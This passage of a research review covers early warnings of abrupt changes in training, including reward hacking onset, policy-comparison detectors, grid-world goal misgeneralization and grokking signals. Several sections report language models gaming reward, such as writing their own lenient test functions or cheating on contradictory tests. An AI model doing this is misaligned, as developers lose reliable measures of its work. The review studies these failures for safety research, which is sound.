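The intended reward may not change before cheating starts either. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating began as that reward leveled off in two models and as it dropped in two others.

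### Measuring the spread across random seeds

A random seed fixes the chance events of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. By training many agents of each size with different seeds, researchers can estimate the probability that an agent of that size learns each strategy. Even if the probability of reward hacking rises gradually with network size, the most common strategy changes at the size where that probability passes one half, and a plot with one agent per size can show an abrupt change.

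In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the learning of skills. They trained small transformers on addition problems of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. The clusters also appeared with a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring had not created them.

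However, successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. Zhao, Qin and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so running enough seeds can separate the two thresholds that are mixed together in the highway plot. Ding found a similar split in self-rewarded language models, where some runs near the critical number of training problems collapsed and others with identical settings did not.

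On the highway, one would train agents of each size from many seeds and count how many block the ramp. If 10% of runs at some size end in blocking, there is a 90% chance of not seeing it in a single run, but a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 29 runs. These rare cases would be a warning while the typical agent still merges. The variance across seeds also rises before the typical behavior changes, and reaches 36% of its maximum when 10% of the agents block. But if blocking is impossible at one size and universal at the next, it can't be detected at the smaller size, however many seeds are used.

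Large models are too expensive to train dozens of times, so Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used small models to forecast hacking in larger ones. Their 325 training runs cover language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights that learned to solve programming problems. In one version of the task, the models were told that a function called run_tests() would check their code, but they were not shown the function. A model could earn full reward by writing its own lenient version of it. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

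The onset of reward hacking varied considerably between runs with identical settings. The median onset of five runs predicted the median of five others with an average error of 24%. The initial hacking rate also predicted onset poorly, since a model that hacked more before training could take longer to reach it.

The forecast comes from a simulator that represents each programming problem by the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems based on which attempts earned more reward than others on the same problem. Deng and colleagues fitted the size of these adjustments to ten runs of the smaller model. For eight new training set-ups with the larger model, the predicted median onset of hacking was off by 11.3% on average. They also used the simulator to choose four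 orderings of the training problems. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings.

This forecast is available before training starts, but it depends on smaller models having already found the exploit on the same set of problems. If only larger networks find the exploit, as in the highway example, the reference runs contain no hacking to learn from.

### Detectors that compare policies

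Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could identify the agents that had changed. Each detector compared the probabilities that a trusted policy and an unknown one assigned to the available actions, and treated a large difference as a warning sign.

They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89% across tasks, so the detectors were useful on some tasks and no better than chance on others.

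Even with a perfect score, these detectors could not have forecast the change, because they need the unknown policy's actions and so can only test a policy that has already been trained. Just below the threshold, a network still merges much as the trusted one does, so comparing the two would give no warning. The distance between two policies also doesn't measure harm. An agent that found a better way to merge would look suspicious, while a small change in action probabilities can have serious consequences and could go unflagged. Such a detector is still valuable if it runs before deployment, because developers can then keep a flagged agent out of use.

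### A warning within one training run

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a signal that precedes reward hacking. They trained a coding model with 14 billion weights on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At intervals, they showed it a fixed collection of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether limited tests would accept it, and what loophole it used. They scored the model by the share of solutions for which it gave clear answers to all three questions, as judged by two other language models.

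The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and hacking reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, those with a high score reached 37% hacking 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The 40-step lead is somewhat uncertain because the researchers chose 0.35 as a descriptive threshold, although they report the same order of events for nearby values.

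The score could raise a false alarm. In a further experiment, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the complete tests at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. The score therefore measures whether the model understands the exploit, and the model hacks only if the reward still favors it.

When the faulty tests returned after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The earlier training had left a change in the weights that made the exploit easier to resume. This is memory rather than clear hysteresis, because the behavior followed the reward in both directions and only the speed differed.

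### Does hacking start abruptly as capability grows?

The cleanest test is to train models of different sizes in the same way. When Beigi and colleagues did this, the final hacking rate was 8% with 1.5 billion weights, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion. They describe the pattern as threshold-like, but it is equally compatible with a gradual increase, because the three results lie almost on a straight line against the logarithm of size. The rate rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and by 17 between 7 and 14 billion.

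Other comparisons of this kind show no threshold, and they differ on how model size affects hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights that learned to answer medical questions from the scores of a weak grader. The share of newly credited points that stronger graders rejected grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, larger models hacked less, but the hacking rate at 32 billion weights was still 11.9% even with the better of two reward designs.

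Comparisons of released models are harder to interpret. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls the evidence linking capability to reward hacking mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Stricter wording in the instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one set of tasks.

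*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The agents wrote large programs and could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. Weaker models had a larger gap between their scores on the two sets. *SpecBench* treats this gap as reward hacking, but it also includes honest failures to make the features work together, which one would expect more often from weaker models.

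None of these comparisons isolates size, because released models also differ in their training. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring a general effect of scale from them. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) shows how much training can matter. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning.

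A gradual trend across models can also hide abrupt changes in individual agents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games and could look up the hidden answer. The agents that hacked often played several games before their first hack, and after it they almost always hacked again.

The 2022 experiments showed that a threshold in network size can occur, but later work has not shown that it is typical. Larger models may understand exploits better, but they can also solve more tasks without them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no significant trend in hacking by release date across all the models they tested, but hacking declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that hacking may have moved to harder tasks. If so, hacking could appear to fade on a fixed set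 of problems as models improve, even though each new model still begins to hack at a higher level of difficulty.

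## A grid-world agent whose strategy changes in steps during training

The agent in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* changes its strategy twice within a single training run, whereas the highway strategies differed between runs. The agent is a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. It sees its own position and the position of a piece of cheese, and moves one cell at a time. If it reaches the cheese on step T, it receives a reward of γ^(T−1). The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so shorter paths give a little larger reward. With γ = 0.98, reaching the cheese in 10 steps gives a reward of 0.83.

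Each attempt starts from a new arrangement of mouse and cheese, called a level. The mixing parameter α is the share of levels in which the cheese is in a random cell; in the rest, it is in the top-left corner.

### Three strategies

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the agent usually goes through three strategies:

- Blind: it moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- Corner-seeking: it takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on the way.
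- Goal-seeking: it takes a shortest path to the cheese.

A strategy's regret is the best possible average reward minus the average reward the strategy earns. For ideal versions of the three strategies at these settings, the regret is about 0.51, 0.37 and 0. During training, the agent's regret stays nearly level for long periods and drops quickly between them.

The grid allows only 14,520 arrangements, so the researchers could write out the whole policy as the probabilities of the four moves in each arrangement. They measured how far this list was from the nearest ideal version of each strategy, and assigned the agent to a strategy when the distance was less than 15% of the largest possible distance. Varying the cutoff between 12% and 16% changes the measured time from blind to corner-seeking by at most 10%. Above 16%, the method detects corner-seeking too early. A warning only slightly before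 the detected change could therefore result from the choice of cutoff.

The researchers trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve combinations of α and γ. A higher γ delayed the change from blind to corner-seeking. With α at 0.6, the change came after about 740 training steps at γ = 0.97 and 990 at γ = 0.98. The delay makes sense because the blind agent wastes moves by bumping into walls, and wasted moves reduce its discounted reward less when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, with α at 0.6 or 0.7, the agents went straight from blind to goal-seeking.

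Near the edge of this region, whether an agent goes through the corner-seeking strategy depends on chance. In a follow-up study, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained 104 agents with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Of these, 79 went through the corner-seeking strategy and 25 skipped it.

### Why a worse strategy can win at first

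The researchers explain these steps with singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not hold a single set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability, which it updates as data arrive. In the version for reinforcement learning, this probability is proportional to exp(−n·G), where n is the number of attempts observed and G is the regret of those weights, estimated from the attempts. (It also includes a factor for the learner's initial beliefs.)

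A strategy's total probability depends on its regret and on how many sets of weights produce it. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose regret is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w and a regret of w², the regret is within ε when |w| < √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the regret is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the regret adds nothing to λ, and a regret that is the sum of the squares of d weights gives λ = d/2. The coefficient therefore measures complexity, because it is high when many weights must have precise values.

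After n attempts, the learner can barely distinguish regrets that differ by less than 1/n. The total probability of a solution is then roughly exp(−nG)·n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is its free energy:

F = nG + λ ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that has less regret. The regret term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so the simple solution can win at first but must lose eventually. The two are equal at the critical sample size n*, where

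n*/ln n* = (complexity gap)/(regret gap)

The measured complexity gap between the blind and corner-seeking strategies is 98. If we assume a regret gap of 0.05, the right-hand side is 1,960 and n* is about 19,000. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Only 200 attempts after the two solutions have equal free energy, the odds in favor of the more complex one are about 8,000 to 1.

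### Measuring the complexity of each strategy

To estimate the coefficient, the researchers start from the trained weights and repeatedly add random noise, while the gradient pulls the regret down and a weak spring pulls the weights back toward their starting point. The estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret. Over 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, they found:

| Strategy | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation between runs |
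|---|---|---|
| Blind | 28 | 6 |
| Corner-seeking | 126 | 47 |
| Goal-seeking | 329 | 85 |

By the d/2 rule, these means correspond to about 57, 252 and 657 weights that must each have a precise value, in a network of nearly 200,000. Each drop in regret came with a rapid rise in the coefficient. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues had found the same "opposing staircases" in a small network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs. They calculated the coefficients of some of its solutions exactly and confirmed by sampling that the Bayesian learner makes the main switch the theory predicts. They then proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that a sudden change in ordinary training has an underlying Bayesian switch.

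### How many levels must reveal the intended goal

A corner-seeking agent competently pursues something other than the cheese, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level are another example. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call the unintended target a proxy goal in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the true one. In the small grid, the corner-seeking agent misses the cheese in 71% of the levels where the cheese is placed at random.

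Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can end with the wrong goal when few levels distinguish it from the true goal. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores the true goal in a share α of levels loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average may therefore accept such an agent if α is at most ε. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and its likelihood depends on what the network tends to learn.

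The researchers then trained agents on sets of mazes in which 0.001% to 10% of the levels were distinguishing. With standard training, the agent pursued the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. When the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough for the agent to pursue the cheese itself.

The free-energy formula suggests why such a threshold would depend on the length of training. In the small grid with γ = 0.98, the corner-seeking strategy has a regret of about 0.62α, so the regret gap to goal-seeking shrinks in proportion to α. If the complexity gap stays at the measured 203, the critical sample sizes are:

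| Share of random levels α | Regret gap | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 34,000 |
| 1% | 0.0062 | 420,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.00062 | 5 million |

Cutting the share to a tenth requires about twelve times as much data. So for any fixed amount of training, agents end up using the corner-seeking strategy if the share is below some threshold. In the dish mazes, substantially longer training made agents slightly more robust.

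The threshold also depends on how the training method chooses levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that estimate the agent's regret in each level, meaning how far its reward falls short of the best possible, and train more often on levels where regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in the distinguishing levels, so these methods train on those levels more often. In the corner mazes, all the methods produced cheese-seeking agents with only 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. However, the methods depend on good estimates of regret. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because agents seldom achieved the best possible reward by chance, so the method underestimated their regret.

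### What could give notice

The coefficient rises during the change in strategy, so its lead time is zero. Estimating it at just one point in training also took about five hours on a graphics processor, while an entire training run took about three.

The coefficient can reveal a change in strategy that ordinary tests miss. In levels with the cheese in the corner, corner-seeking and goal-seeking agents both behave perfectly and have zero regret. When the researchers estimated the coefficient on these levels alone, it often still spiked when the agent switched between the two strategies, although the estimates varied much more from run to run. A developer who had no levels that distinguish the two strategies might therefore notice that something had changed without being able to tell what it was.

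Critical slowing down may be absent because the free-energy formula compares two solutions that can be far apart in weight space, and the old one need not change when the new one's free energy falls below it. The Maxwell point in vegetation is similar.

The coefficient is also a poor measure of recovery. For a single weight w with a regret of kw²/2, gradient descent brings the weight back to zero at a rate proportional to k, but λ is 1/2 for every positive k. A solution can therefore lose nearly all its stability without any change in its true coefficient. The estimate should fall somewhat earlier than the true coefficient, because the spring holds the weight close to its starting point when k is very small. But a falling estimate would be an unreliable warning, since in these agents it also declined gradually during the goal-seeking phase, after which no further change followed.

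Elliott and colleagues looked for earlier signs inside the network. They measured susceptibilities, which describe how the complexity of each part of the network would change if a particular starting arrangement became slightly more common. Although the blind agent treats all arrangements alike, its susceptibilities already separated the arrangements in which it could reach the cheese from most of the others.

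Two small groups of arrangements also stood out. In one, the mouse starts on the top row and the cheese lies just below the corner. In the other, the mouse starts in the left column and the cheese lies just to the right of the corner. An agent that follows the wall to the corner ends up next to the cheese without touching it, so these may be the easiest arrangements for learning that the corner is not the goal.

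Elliott and colleagues tested whether the two groups mattered by removing them from training. As a control, they instead removed the groups' mirror images at the opposite corner.

| Training levels | Goal-seeking by step 5,000 | Goal-seeking by the end |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 91% |
| Mirror-image groups removed | 37% | 89% |
| The two groups removed | 18% | 67% |

Before either change of strategy, the susceptibilities had identified levels that affect whether the agent ever reaches the final strategy. This could help someone who wants to encourage or prevent a change by adjusting the training data. However, the susceptibilities do not show when the change will come, and two-thirds of the agents reached the final strategy without those levels.

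### Forecasting from the measured gaps

In principle, the critical sample size can be used to forecast when the agent will switch to the next solution. Calculating it requires that solution's regret and coefficient, which are available only if earlier runs have found the solution. Both are known for the small grid, so it is a good place to try the forecast.

The forecast is far too early. The agent makes 9,600 attempts per training step, so even the 19,000 attempts in the illustration would put the first change at about the second step. With the calculated regret gap of 0.14 instead of the assumed 0.05, the critical sample size is about 6,100, which is less than one step. The actual change came after about 990 steps, or 9.5 million attempts. The formula would give that number only if the regret gap were about 0.00017.

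The formula also gets the order of the strategies wrong. The ratio of complexity gap to regret gap is about 700 for the change from blind to corner-seeking and 540 for corner-seeking to goal-seeking, so goal-seeking overtakes corner-seeking before corner-seeking overtakes blind. A Bayesian learner that followed the formula would switch directly from blind to goal-seeking after about 5,000 attempts, but in training, 23 of the 25 agents went through all three strategies.

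The formula also mispredicts the effect of α. As α rises from 0.4 to 0.6 at γ = 0.98, the regret gap between blind and corner-seeking grows from about 0.12 to 0.14. If the complexity gap stays the same, the formula predicts that the change should come about a fifth earlier, but it came later, after about 990 steps instead of 850.

Some of the disagreement may come from the estimated coefficients, which vary widely between runs, and from terms the formula leaves out. Chen and colleagues add a constant to each solution's free energy to account for, among other things, the learner's initial beliefs. Such constants matter most when n is small, as it is here.

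A purely statistical forecast did much better. The researchers fitted the number of steps before the change from blind to corner-seeking with

steps = −180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

The fit explains 99.3% of the variation, and its largest error is about 9%. It gives a forecast before training starts, but these accuracy figures come from the same runs used to fit it. It also does not identify the settings at which the change never happens. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, it predicts a change at about 1,740 steps, although no agent with those settings ever became corner-seeking.

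Free energy has not predicted timing well in other networks either. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether a larger drop in free energy goes with a faster change. The relationship held only weakly among 168 small networks that suddenly learned to generalize in modular arithmetic. In the kind of network that Chen and colleagues studied, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the changes.

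We would expect a weak relationship if random pushes move the network from one solution to another. The wait would then depend on the height of the barrier between the solutions, which can be high or low even when they differ greatly in free energy. Lakkapragada notes that nobody yet has a principled way to estimate these barriers.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theory is weakest where it applies results about a Bayesian learner to an agent trained by gradient descent. The Bayesian learner weighs all solutions at once and moves its probability to a better one as soon as the data justify it, however far away that solution is. Gradient descent changes one set of weights a little at a time, so it can remain at a solution long after a better one exists, or reach a nearby solution that the Bayesian learner would skip. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of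 the Regret Landscape* presents the precise relationship between the two as an open problem. The meaning of n is also uncertain, because this agent uses each batch of attempts for one update and then discards it.

A rival explanation does not require a Bayesian learner. Chen and colleagues point to research on simpler networks in which gradient descent moves from one saddle to the next. A saddle is an unstable point where the slope is zero but some directions lead downward, like a mountain pass. Training slows near each one, just as the two agents sharing a resource slowed near their basin boundary. Regret falls and complexity grows in steps, as in the Bayesian account, but each plateau is a long transient, so it has no recovery rate that could fall to zero.

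To help distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could make copies of the agent's weights in the middle of a plateau, disturb each copy in a different random direction and continue training. If the plateau is a stable solution, small disturbances should fade. If it is a saddle, some should grow, and those copies should change strategy at noticeably different times from the undisturbed agent.

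## Warning signs before sudden generalization in training

Most networks get better at new examples while they learn their training examples. In grokking, a network fits the training examples early and generalizes only much later, often abruptly. A standard task is addition modulo 97, in which the network sees two numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained ten small networks on a fifth of all pairs. The networks got the training pairs right after about 500 steps but took about 14,400 steps on average to reach 99% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

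These networks learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and choose no actions, so they are not agents. Researchers study them because grokking happens repeatedly under the same settings, so anyone can check how early a proposed warning came. Like the grid-world mouse, they spend a long time on a plateau before they change. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that the abruptness depends partly on the measure chosen, and that findings from such simple tasks may not carry over to realistic ones.

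### Why generalization comes late

A network can fit its training data by memorizing the answers or by learning the general rule. According to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the general solution needs smaller weights for the same training error. Most grokking experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favors the general solution. Researchers disagree about what happens before the network generalizes, and their accounts imply different warning signs.

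In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solves a linear model in which some combinations of weights can change without affecting the training answers. Once the network has fit the data, only weight decay acts on these combinations, and the memorized information in them fades slowly at a fixed rate. Accuracy can still jump, because an answer becomes correct only when the remaining error is too small to change it. Recovery from a disturbance would be slow throughout the plateau but would not slow further as the jump approached.

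*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the memorizing state as stable, with a barrier that the network crosses because of randomness in its training batches. If so, no indicator could predict when the network will generalize. But batch noise is not necessary for grokking. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) removed this noise by using all the training data in every update, and their networks still grokked on three tasks.

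*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which the two solutions exchange stability and the change shows hysteresis. Critical slowing down need not precede such a change, as is also the case at the Maxwell point in vegetation.

### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a warning that does not depend on any of these accounts. It measures how much the order of two training updates matters:

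1. Save the current weights and pick two random batches of training data, A and B.
2. Update the weights on A and then on B, and note where they end up.
3. Go back to the saved weights and update on B and then on A.
4. Divide the distance between the two end points by the product of the lengths of the two first steps.

The result is the commutator defect:

defect = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|step A|·|step B|)

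where θ_AB and θ_BA are the end points. For example, suppose that a network has a single weight, now at 4. Update A moves it halfway toward 0, and update B moves it halfway toward 8. With A first, the weight goes to 2 and then to 5. With B first, it goes to 6 and then to 3. The end points are 2 apart and each first step has a length of 2, so the defect is 2/(2·2) = 0.5. If A always subtracted 2 and B always added 2, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. Order matters when the slope of the training error changes from place to place, so the defect is a measure of curvature.

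The defect can also rise without any increase in curvature. If the weight starts at 2 and the targets are 0 and 4, the distances halve but the defect doubles to 1. Updates tend to shrink as a network fits its data, which might raise the defect by itself. Smaller updates are probably not the whole explanation, though, because Xu's companion study of modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), found much smaller defects in networks without weight decay, which also fit their training data.

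Xu takes the median of several measurements at each checkpoint. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

### Results on SCAN

SCAN is a language-like task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained 13 networks on 2,048 commands. Twelve grokked, and the alarm came before the change in 11 of them. The table shows those 11 runs.

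| Learning rate | Runs | Step of the alarm | Step of grokking | Lead as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 97% |
| 0.00005 | 3 | 1,000–2,000 | 14,000–27,000 | 86–93% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 700–1,700 | 6,500–7,200 | 76–89% |
| 0.0005 | 3 | 1,000–1,500 | 1,800–16,000 | 44–91% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 800 | 1,700 | 53% |

The alarm preceded grokking by an average of 53% to 97% of the time to grokking, depending on the learning rate. On a second task, tracking how deeply parentheses are nested, the alarm came first in all 15 runs that grokked, with leads of 17% to 98%.

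The size of the lead depends on when a network counts as having grokked. In these figures, that is after three tests in a row with at least 98% accuracy. When Xu lowered the threshold to 95%, the average lead in the three SCAN runs at a learning rate of 0.0001 fell from 5,767 steps to 2,033. Much of the original lead therefore covered a period in which the network was already generalizing.

Smoothing can reverse the order in which changes appear. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks a signal computed from recent weight updates. The error on held-out data changed before the signal with a window of 10 updates, but after it with a window of 20.

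### The scaling law

Xu fits the SCAN leads with

lead = 0.149·t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network groks. The fit explains 99% of the variation, and Xu takes the exponent above 1 to mean that slower runs give proportionally more warning.

For the slowest run, with t = 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 139,600 steps, which would put the alarm about 24,600 steps before training began. The measured lead was 112,000 steps. For any t above about 39,000, the formula gives a lead longer than the run itself.

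The power law's good fit is misleading because the lead is defined as t minus the step of the alarm. The alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while t ranged from 1,700 to 115,000, so nearly all the variation in the lead comes from t. A simpler rule, lead = t − 1,500, has an average error of about 520 steps over the 11 runs, compared with about 3,000 for the power law. Without the slowest run, the average errors fall to about 420 steps for the simpler rule and 550 for the power law.

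An exponent above 1 follows almost automatically. If the alarm always comes at step c and generalization comes at step t, the lead is t − c, and its slope against t on logarithmic axes is t/(t − c), which is greater than 1 for every t above c. Xu found exponents of 1.13 for the parentheses task and 1.27 for modular arithmetic and presents the agreement as a sign of a universal property, but an alarm that came early in every run, for whatever reason, would produce the same pattern.

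Neither formula can forecast grokking, because both need t as an input. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the alarm went off at step 1,500 in two SCAN runs, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

### False alarms and interventions

In the arithmetic study, Xu trained networks on six operations, and they never generalized on two of them. On those two, the defect still rose to between 30 and 50 times its starting value, well past the alarm rule's tenfold threshold. On the other four, it eventually rose to at least 500 times its starting value. But the early curves overlapped, so an observer could not have told the two groups apart when the alarm went off. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

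Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay on SCAN and the parentheses task. Here, "no false positives" means that none of the six runs grokked. A false-alarm rate would instead be the share of control runs in which the defect crossed the threshold.

Interventions give no consistent evidence that the defect causes grokking. In modular arithmetic, pushing the weights along the directions the defect picks out did not change the timing of grokking in any of 27 runs. On SCAN, one large push prevented grokking within the training budget. Repeatedly adding small amounts of noise made grokking happen earlier, at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 for the fastest ordinary run. That is a speedup of about 11%, though Xu reports 32%. On the parentheses task, one push cut the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500.

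Xu also confined the updates to the few directions that training had used most, which delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. In modular arithmetic, however, confining them completely to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, so the results with complete confinement mainly show that 16 directions are too few.

### Spectral entropy

Truong and colleagues look at the network's internal activity instead of its updates. They feed in 512 training examples and record the activity of the last layer before the output, which has 128 dimensions. They then find the independent directions in which this activity varies and the share p_k of the variance along each. The spectral entropy is

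H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln 128

The entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all 128 directions and 0 if it lies along one. An even spread over n directions gives an entropy of ln n/ln 128. The entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to 0.61 at grokking, which corresponds to going from an even spread over 44 directions to an even spread over 19.

In all ten runs on modular addition, the entropy fell by more than 0.05 within a 1,000-step window before the network suddenly generalized (grokked). The drop came an average of 1,020 steps before grokking, or about 7% of the run. On a harder task, combining reorderings of five objects, the same drop preceded grokking in only 5 of 10 runs.

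The average entropy at the moment of grokking was 0.609. Truong and colleagues describe this value as a critical threshold that the entropy crosses before grokking, but in one run the entropy was still 0.654 when grokking occurred, so it had not yet crossed 0.609.

They use the distance to this threshold to forecast the remaining time:

remaining time = 245,000·(H − 0.609)^1.65

The reported error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made just before grokking, when hardly any time is left to predict. A typical forecast has a 95% range of about 6,000 steps either way, in runs of about 14,400 steps. The reported average warning of 12,370 steps is counted from the point where the forecast error first falls below 20%, and nobody can identify that point until the network has grokked.

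The researchers compare this formula to critical slowing down, but it implies that the entropy speeds up as it approaches the threshold. At a tenth of the distance, the entropy approaches about 4.5 times as fast. The researchers also did not measure recovery from disturbances.

In one experiment, mixing a tenth of another example's internal activity into each example at every step kept the entropy from falling, and grokking came about 5,000 steps later on average. When the overall size of the weights was also held to its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps. This suggests that the fall in entropy matters for generalization, although the mixing may have disrupted training in other ways.

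A control with a simpler type of network produced a clear false alarm. The network did not generalize within 80,000 steps, even though its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold. One case is not enough to estimate how often false alarms happen.

### The dimension of gradient cascades

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, borrows a method from earthquake models. The gradient has one entry per weight, and Wang places these entries on an artificial graph that links each one to a few others. Each entry in the largest tenth passes 30% of its value to its neighbors, which may push some of them over the same cutoff. The size of the cascade is the number of times an entry passes on part of its value.

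The largest cascade in a network grows in proportion to N^D, where N is the number of weights and D is the cascade dimension. Independent random gradients give D = 1, so a network with ten times as many weights has cascades ten times as large. In modular addition, D was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, so ten times as many weights would correspond to cascades about 13 and 8 times as large, respectively.

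The crossing of D = 1 coincides with grokking, so it gives no advance warning. It can also be detected only afterward. Calculating D requires networks of several sizes, which grok at very different times, and the crossing appears only when Wang aligns them by the moment each one grokked.

D stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked, which makes them a useful negative control. Wang reports that the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before grokking. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 in networks that grokked and 1.75 in the others. But grokking occurred anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000, so some of the successful networks may already have grokked by epoch 100. Wang did not test how often an alarm based on this difference would be wrong. Wang also did not intervene on D, and only checked that measuring it did not create the result.

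In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), D crossed in the opposite direction, rising from 0.90 to 1.20. The networks learned XOR, a logical function with only four possible inputs, and were trained on all four. The study therefore concerns an abrupt change in learning, not delayed generalization to new examples.

### Variance, autocorrelation and recovery

None of these signals is a classical indicator. Nobody appears to have tested whether lag-1 autocorrelation rises before grokking. A few studies come close to testing variance or recovery.

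In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the share of all number pairs included in training as their control parameter. For each share and each of many moduli, they trained 50 networks with different random seeds and measured how strongly the internal activity concentrated in its five leading directions. The variance of this measure across seeds peaked near a training share of about 40%, and the peak grew with the modulus. Their data fit continued growth much better than the levelling off expected from a smooth change. Grokking is therefore one of the few cases with some evidence for a "phase transition" in the physicist's sense.

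Bi and colleagues measured the variance at the end of training, so their result concerns where the threshold lies, not when a given network will cross it. It also leaves open whether the old state loses its stability. One of their tests gave some evidence of two coexisting states at the largest moduli, but the results from different seeds did not fall into two groups.

Variance within a run has so far not provided advance warning of sudden generalization. In a toy model of how language models learn to reason, *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that the variance of solution length peaks as the model learns each problem, not before.

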